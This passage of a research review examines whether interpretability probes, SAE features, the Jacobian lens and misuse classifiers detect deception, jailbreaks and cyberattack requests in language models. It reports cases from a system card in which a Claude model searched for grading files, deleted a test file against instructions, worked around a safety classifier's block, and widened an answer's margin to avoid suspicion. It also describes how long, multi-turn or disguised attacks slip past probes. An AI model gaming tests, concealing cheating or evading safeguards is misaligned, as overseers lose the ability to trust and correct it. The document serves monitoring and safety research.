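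The last figure is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. Two other checks suggest that part of the gain is real. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the top three in only eight. A safety team can therefore expect some benefit from a specialised probe if it knows which kind of deception it is looking for, but it can't choose a probe this way for deception it hasn't foreseen.

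The default probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. A probe trained on an instruction to give convenient answers scored 0.697 on the same part of MASK. When a Boeing spokesperson in one MASK scenario truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the default probe flagged the reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on outright lies correctly treated it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to departures from what the role calls for, and in this scenario the role called for a lie.

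Narrow training data is the better explanation for most of these failures. When the researchers trained a new probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A single direction could therefore separate the two classes in each of those nine datasets, but the default probe had learned a different direction. A probe trained within a dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks, so these results don't show that the nine datasets share a signal of deception.

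### Liars' Bench and scores below chance

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of lies that differ in what the model lies about and why. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples from DolusChat, a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The results below are for a logistic regression probe at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

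| Part of Liars' Bench | What the model lies about | AUROC, one-fifth of the way through | AUROC, two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

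With an AUROC of 0.13, the probe gives an honest reply a higher deception score than a lie 87% of the time. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87 on that test but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on the Convincing Game. A user would therefore need to know what kind of lie to expect before knowing which way to read the score. A similar reversal appeared in the original Liars' Bench study, where a probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on the same test.

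Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge, though they acknowledge that the difference between the training data and the benchmark probably contributed. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe responds to confident assertion. A fabrication usually asserts something with confidence, but in this test the lie is a claim not to know something and the honest reply admits the knowledge. Such a probe would score the test backwards even if the model represented both kinds of deception the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing false denials of knowledge with true ones.

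More flexible probes did not solve the problem. A probe that could also use products of coordinates, like the one that helped Lee and Kondor detect policy mismatches, averaged 0.42 across the four tests and two depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. More varied lies in the training data did not solve it either. Training on all three DolusChat categories together was not the best option on any test, although Kumar found that varied styles helped. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences between their probes may be noise, but some scores are too far below 0.5 to dismiss as noise.

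To estimate the upper limit on performance, the researchers trained another probe on half of each test set. It scored 0.95 on the Knowledge Report at the greater depth. However, this probe used activations recorded after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, so its score does not show that the activations of the original reply contain the same signal.

### Whether SAE features make better classifiers

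Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might help with this problem by separating concepts that overlap in the activations. A probe on SAE features could then pick out deception and ignore style. The features cannot add information, because the SAE computes them from the activations, so any advantage would have to come from making the right distinction easier to learn from limited or misleading examples.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with standard methods across 113 classification datasets. It tested four difficult conditions: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, incorrect labels, and test inputs that differ from the training inputs. On average, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on the original activations in all four conditions. Adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner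 could choose from did not consistently improve results either. SAE probes may still help on individual datasets, but these results give a safety team no general reason to expect better detection from SAE features.

Moustafa and colleagues compared original activations with SAE features for detecting deception in particular. In Gemma 2 27B, logistic regression averaged 0.50 on the four parts of Liars' Bench with the original activations and 0.48 with SAE features. Both averages are at chance, so the experiment can't show which representation is better at detecting deception. It shows only that switching to SAE features did not fix the probe's failure to transfer.

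### Harmful requests inside jailbreaks

Detectors of harmful requests face a similar problem when a user hides a request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, studied probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a safety system that reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. SafeSwitch activates its extra refusal mechanism only if the probe flags the prompt. Doda took probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on new harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The false alarms below come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

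| Share of prompts that the probe flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but false alarms were already frequent, and they would matter even more in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless. The main difficulty was the jailbreak text wrapped around a request, not new wording alone, since the probes detected at least 96% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

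Doda's probes base their decision only on 64 weighted sums of the activation. Doda took the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak and measured how much of its squared length lay in the subspace that these sums can register. The share was between 2.4% and 3.5%, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a share of about 1.6%, so the probes registered almost nothing of what distinguished the missed jailbreaks. Using 1,024 sums instead of 64 raised detection slightly in Llama and Mistral and lowered it in OLMo3. A wider probe can register more directions, but training on plain requests does not teach it to use the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

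The probes' results also depend on which token they read. Doda applied the same probes to the original request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and all 279 requests triggered the probe. This suggests that the signal was present earlier in the prompt and had faded by the last token. The evidence is limited, because harmless prompts can also score high at some token. Flagging any prompt with a high score at any token caught all the jailbreaks, but also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest.

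Doda got better results by using the whole sequence of activations in the user's message. The method compresses each activation to 64 principal components and uses two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states. One is trained on harmful prompts and the other on harmless ones. The score is the log of the ratio of the sequence's probabilities under the two models, divided by the sequence's length. With the same plain training data as before, this detected 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and reduced false alarms to between 6% and 15%, so new training examples were not the only remedy. However, the method may partly be detecting the length or style of the wrapper, and Doda lists jailbreaks of controlled length as future work. A harmless request in the same wrapper would be a useful control.

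### Why accuracy on deception is so hard to establish

People can usually agree on whether a request asks for help with a weapon, but they cannot tell from a false statement alone whether a model meant to deceive, because that depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind consider this the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To measure how accurately a detector identifies it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples.

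Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without planning to fool a predator, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent concludes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants from those groups in more critical language. It might have been hiding the bias from a monitor, or it might only have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming a goal, such as getting food, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

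Role-play makes the labels doubtful even when the false statement is blatant. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the US President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short piece of fiction that described the agent's posture and gaze. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines on stage is not trying to fool the audience. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and all but one rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real users. They also asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt most probably had, because the yes-or-no question might have drawn attention to the artificial setting. Gemini often named AI safety research. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario in Apollo's tests, where the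 model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona, so a high AUROC there may measure how well a probe detects a model playing a deceiver.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to determine what a model believes, then label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, although it almost always dropped its MASK personas when told to stop role-playing. They take this as a sign that the Qwen instruction had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its false claim an honest mistake. They modelled this experiment on the Convincing Game, so probes' relatively high scores on that test may not be evidence that the probes detect lies.

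Smith and colleagues then examine five ways around the problem and consider them all useful but insufficient. The most direct is to ignore the model's intentions and detect statements it believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and any deception that involves a lie would include one. But the labels still depend on the model's beliefs, and it is unclear whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood.

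Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is fairly reliable. But a detector trained and tested on such cases may recognise only written plans to deceive. If the model deceived without writing about it, the case would be labelled "honest", and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. Future models may also reason more without words, or learn to disguise what they write.

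Researchers can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further, to implant a known belief and then have it lie about that belief. They still have to check that the belief took hold, usually by asking the model. A model that lies convincingly is a useful test case, but it will fail this check because it also lies when researchers ask. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using beliefs that affect what the model does, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes its advice, because they can look for the effect without asking.

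Studying deception in more natural settings has a similar advantage, because an agent that runs code or uses other tools can act in ways that contradict what it tells people. But such behaviour has many possible causes, and much of it may be a reflex that training happened to reward. Smith and colleagues still consider this research among the most promising directions, partly because a detector that catches specific bad behaviour in agents would be useful whether or not the behaviour is strategic.

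The remaining option is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises. This can work only if strategic deception and the lies in the training data have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether it has worked, and that a developer would need that evidence before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, because of a detector's reading. They do not claim that the approach will fail. Apollo's probe was trained on simple facts and scored an AUROC above 0.96 on insider trading, which would be strong evidence of such generalisation if it were clear that the trading bot was trying to deceive anyone.

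## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses what is measured

Even if a detector worked on every new dataset, the model might not use the information the detector finds. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small example. A network stores the same value in both entries of its activation, as in (3, 3) or (7, 7), but its output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that entry does not change the output.

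A company that only wants to flag certain inputs can rely on the unused copy as long as the two copies agree, but someone who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour needs the copy the model uses. To find out which information a model uses, researchers change its activations while it runs. A necessity test removes the measured information and checks whether the behaviour changes. A sufficiency test adds the information and checks whether the behaviour appears. A specificity test checks whether the intervention leaves the model's other abilities intact.

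### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool called the Jacobian lens, which its researchers put through all three tests (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Unlike probes, which start from labelled examples, the lens starts from an activation's effect on the model's later words.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in a middle layer changes slightly. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 passages of text and took the average:

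*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) over all prompts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*,

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation in layer *l* at token *t*. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ approximates its effect on the final layer, and the model's own output matrix converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later.

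For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, which is 8. The method also assigns every token a direction in each layer, so researchers can add or remove the "spider" direction. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of activation space that can be reached by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

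### Removing, adding and checking for damage

The spider question takes two steps because the model has to identify the animal before it can recall the number of legs. To test whether J-space is necessary for such questions, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, since without them it might have failed only because it couldn't name the answer. The strongest version of the removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on a set of two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero.

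Necessity tests can mislead in both directions. If a model has a backup route, removing one copy of the information changes nothing, as in the earlier network where either of two units could produce the output. If the removal damages the model more broadly, performance will fall even on tasks that don't require the information.

To test sufficiency, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap made the answer matching the replacement the model's first choice in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping amounts that are already present has an advantage over adding a direction because it keeps the change closer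 to a normal size, whereas a large enough push along many related directions can change an answer.

A swap also removes the original concept, so it is not a pure test of sufficiency. In a purer test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added a single direction, such as "lightning", to the activations for the user's message. In most trials, the model named the planted concept when it reached the point of reporting one. In the lightning example, it did not use the word earlier in its reply.

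The removal was selective, but it impaired more than two-step reasoning. Even the strongest removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, classifying sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. But performance on summarisation, translation, trivia and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. If someone removed a direction for "this is a test" and the model also became worse at translation, general damage could explain a change in its behaviour just as well as a loss of suspicion that it was being tested.

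A narrower removal in the same paper bears more directly on safety claims. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, in transcripts where an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the removal undid most of the training's effect without making the original model less honest. The effect was less specific to the trained model on a second benchmark, where the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

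### What the concept swaps establish

The swap in the spider experiment might have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the answers themselves. If both swaps worked by the same route, they should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model. This supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

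The same swap can also redirect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. The success rate was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present.

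These results do not show that J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To test that, the researchers found a direction for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a J-space part, which explained roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's J-space values at their original levels, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through J-space in later layers.

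Whether the model uses a concept also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on each of eight passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, but swapping it for "French" changed the model's output in only two. The model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

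A model can also act on information that a given tool does not find. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines at about the right column, although the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. The numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the line's length.

### What averaging over prompts leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian to separate the model's general readiness to mention a concept from how the concept is used in a particular prompt. But the averaged lens can miss effects that depend on context. Suppose a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it matters in every prompt. A direction that affects the output only after a rare trigger would also contribute little to an average over ordinary text. And because a Jacobian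 describes the effects of small changes, it may not accurately predict the effects of large ones.

The lens also has only one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Its output may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether those layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to read them. They consider the tool useful for monitoring but do not claim it is sufficient, partly because a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without involving J-space at all.

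They compared the Jacobian lens with an older method, the tuned lens, which is a set of linear maps trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. The tuned lens predicted the next token better at every depth, but it was a worse guide to what the model was using. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's direction for the same concept.

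### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the direction found by a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. In layer 20, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model uses information along that direction, although most answers stayed the same.

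The researchers then used an SAE with 16,384 features to find which parts of the direction were responsible. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is far more than chance would produce but still a small minority. They then removed 16 features at a time.

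| Features removed (16 in each case) | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. Removing the aligned features also took away more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers changed. Removing 54 shared features raised the share of changed answers to 27%, the paper's headline figure, but the comparison at 16 features is fairer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features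 on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for features that ranked highly only for the probe.

The top row of the table narrows the claim in the title. The researchers chose the 16 features in that row using only the probe's weights and the features' activity, not the model's answers, and removing them had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. The probe was therefore a good guide to what the model uses when the ranking accounted for how active each feature was, but a poor one when it used alignment alone.

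The intervention also did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", so the name "deception features" would have misdescribed their role. The check for damage was also narrow. Every answer was still "True" or "False" and next-token probabilities shifted only slightly, but this is much weaker evidence of specificity than Gurnee and colleagues got by testing a range of tasks.

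Directions that detect the same behaviour well can also differ in whether removing them reduces it. In informal tests on Gemma 2, removing the logistic regression direction for refusal reduced refusals, but removing the difference-of-means direction did not. The reverse was true for sycophancy in Llama 3. All of these directions detected their target behaviour well.

### Whether discovery scores predict the effect of an edit

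Researchers usually find SAE features by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, and then edit those features to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether the first step is a good guide to the second. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this. Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. (They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is an illustration and not a test.)

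Part of the problem is that ordinary prompts vary the activations in only some directions. Suppose every prompt produces an activation (*x*, 0). One network outputs the first entry, and another outputs the first entry plus five times the second. The two networks give the same output on every prompt. But if researchers add 1 to the second entry, the first network's output stays the same and the second network's output rises by 5. Researchers can't distinguish the two networks using any score computed from ordinary activations and outputs. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which covers correlations, differences between class averages, and probe weights.

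Researchers who have access to the model can get the missing information from its gradient, ∇*F*, which gives the sensitivity of the output *F* to each number in the activation. If an edit changes the activation by Δ, its approximate effect is

*α* = average of Δ·∇*F* over prompts.

Computing the gradient's estimate, *α*, takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The researchers compared *α* with the effect implied by a linear probe in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. For features selected by their main discovery method, the median ratio of *α* to the probe's estimate was between 2.8% and 4.6%, depending on the model. The results of small steering experiments matched *α* almost exactly.

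When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored worse than guessing partly because they counted a prediction of no change as a wrong direction. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt.

The gradient was also better for choosing what to edit. In 28 comparisons across the four models, it identified the candidate feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the discovery score and once for the probe's weight. However, the approximation became inaccurate for most features when the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, so a strong intervention still needs its own test. None of the tasks concerned safety, but a team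 choosing which "deception" feature to suppress would face the same problem.

This is compatible with the truth-probe experiment, where the features with the highest sensitivity had little effect when removed. Tiwari and colleagues had ranked those features by the gradient alone, but for a removal, *α* also depends on how active the feature is. Removing a feature that is never active changes nothing, however sensitive the output would be to it. Steering adds the same amount of a direction on every prompt, so *α* does not depend on the feature's activity.

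### When an intervention opens its own pathway

A successful intervention can also mislead researchers about what the model normally uses. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of the activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes to match the second input, the copied part seems to carry the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that when researchers copy along a direction or subspace, the patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

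*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) restates Makelov et al.'s toy network, which has three internal units. For an input *x*, the first and third units hold *x* and the second always holds 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit contributes to it.

We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each, and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network produces for an input of 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, even though it took the value from a unit that has no effect on the output and wrote it into a unit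 that is normally zero.

To catch such cases, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part that has no effect on the next step of the network and a part that does. If patching along the second part alone has a much smaller effect than patching along the whole direction, they call the result an illusion.

Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the right answer. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The correct explanation loses 80% of its effect, so it counts as an illusion. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, a loss of only 60%, so that direction scores better on the test than the correct one.

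These figures depend on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues leave the registered part at its original length but report that Makelov's code rescaled it to 1. After rescaling, the registered part is the same for both directions, and patching along it gives the full output of 5, so neither direction counts as an illusion. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' expectation that rescaling would make the correct direction look even worse. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one in this network.

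Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Real inputs will usually vary the activations partly in directions that the next step ignores, so they regard such results as ordinary facts about the network's geometry. They find the evidence from real models weak too. In one experiment, GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". It gives the right name 91.6% of the time. Patching single directions in its MLP layers, which process each token separately, changed the name as intended in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find the relevant direction at all. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a more lenient measure, the change in the gap between the two names' scores.

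The reply is a strong objection to the test, but it doesn't remove the underlying worry. When a patch works perfectly on a dormant unit, it shows that the unit could control the output. But a developer explaining why a model behaved well needs to identify what produced the output in normal use, and the dormant unit did not produce it.

Later work helps with the second question. The proof by Guo and colleagues explains why observing the network is not enough, since its inputs only produce activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*), which don't show the second unit's influence. A practical check is to hold one pathway at its normal value during a swap, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude. In the toy network, holding the second unit at 0 returns the misleading patch's output to 1 and leaves the correct patch's output at 5. But researchers can only hold a pathway fixed if they already suspect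 it, and they have little reason to suspect a dormant one.

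## What developers have concluded from these measurements in released models

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how they use internal measurements on released models. Google DeepMind built probes that screen requests to Gemini for cyberattacks. This requires only a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic has used several tools to investigate what its Claude models knew while they misbehaved and whether they suspected they were being tested. Conclusions about what a model knew or suspected need much more support than screening requests does.

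### Misuse probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request instead might double the cost. Probes reuse activations that Gemini already computes, and the best probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model.

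The simplest design, a mean linear probe, failed on long inputs. It scores each token with a weighted sum and averages the scores. If each of an attack's 100 tokens scores 10 and every harmless token scores −1, the average for a 200-token prompt is 4.5. If the same attack is placed in 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Prompts of this length are realistic for Gemini, which accepts about a million tokens.

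Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. The researchers chose a compromise that calculates a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest of these averages. In the table below, "disguised attacks" are requests that another model rewrote as stories.

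| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe (learns how much weight to give each token) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
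| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in its training data | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The last column combines all the error rates, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare. The mean linear probe had a weighted error of 6.2% even though it missed almost every long attack, so a developer who looked only at the combined figure could have deployed it.

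Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different kinds of input. They trained theirs on short attacks, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as questions about how hackers carried out a famous breach.

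They then paired the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash. The pair had a lower error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper also claims that one redesigned probe outperformed all the language models, but its results give that probe an error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that such a pairing keeps most of the language model's performance at little more than the probe's cost.

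Google used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini. The deployment rests on the claim that the probes detect misuse, which the researchers supported with test sets that differed from the training data. This claim does not require showing that the probe responds to malicious intent rather than to some mixture of security vocabulary and phrasing. But the selected probe missed 42.5% of disguised attacks, so a low score is poor evidence that a request is harmless. The researchers also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

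### Feature names as evidence of what Claude knew

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview makes several other kinds of claims. A system card describes a new model and the developer's tests of it. Anthropic released this model in April 2026 only to selected partners, for use in cyber defence. Most of the analyses of the model's internals used earlier versions, which misbehaved more often than the final one.

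The researchers used an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They also used emotion vectors, directions they derived by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. A third tool, the activation verbalizer, is a copy of an earlier version of the model that they trained to describe the activation at a single token in words.

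During training, Anthropic used SAE features to find transcripts for people to review. An automated process picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The researchers flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying of the rest. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored.

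This too is a detection claim, and reading the transcript is enough to confirm each find. A feature could be useful even if its label were wrong. But people read only the flagged transcripts, so this process cannot show how much bad behaviour the features missed.

Claims about what the model knew depend on the feature labels being right. In one training task, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. According to Anthropic, the model internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. But the label summarizes other texts that activate the feature, and nothing in the transcript can confirm that it applies here.

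The labels could also mislead in another case, in which a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then wrote a version with a place for the user to add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, which would suggest deliberate deception, but the activation verbalizer described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

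Anthropic also draws a conclusion from features that were inactive. Researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active while it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. Another case in the same card undermines this kind of evidence. When the model deleted a test file against instructions, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspect that the SAE had never learned one. An SAE could also miss an intention to look up an answer. The model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time of the search, which is better evidence that it was an accident.

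After seeing the answer, the model submitted it and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer's output described cheating while keeping deniability. From episodes like this, Anthropic concludes that earlier versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their text left this unclear. The two tools agree, but both read the same model's activations, which also hold information about the text it is processing. The model had written that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the concealment was already visible in the text. A useful control would be to show the model the same transcript, presented as someone else's work. If the same features were active, their activity in the original episode would be weak evidence that the model knew it was deceiving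 anyone.

### What happened when Anthropic steered emotions and risk features

Anthropic tested claims about causes by steering the model. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue it many times while they added different vectors.

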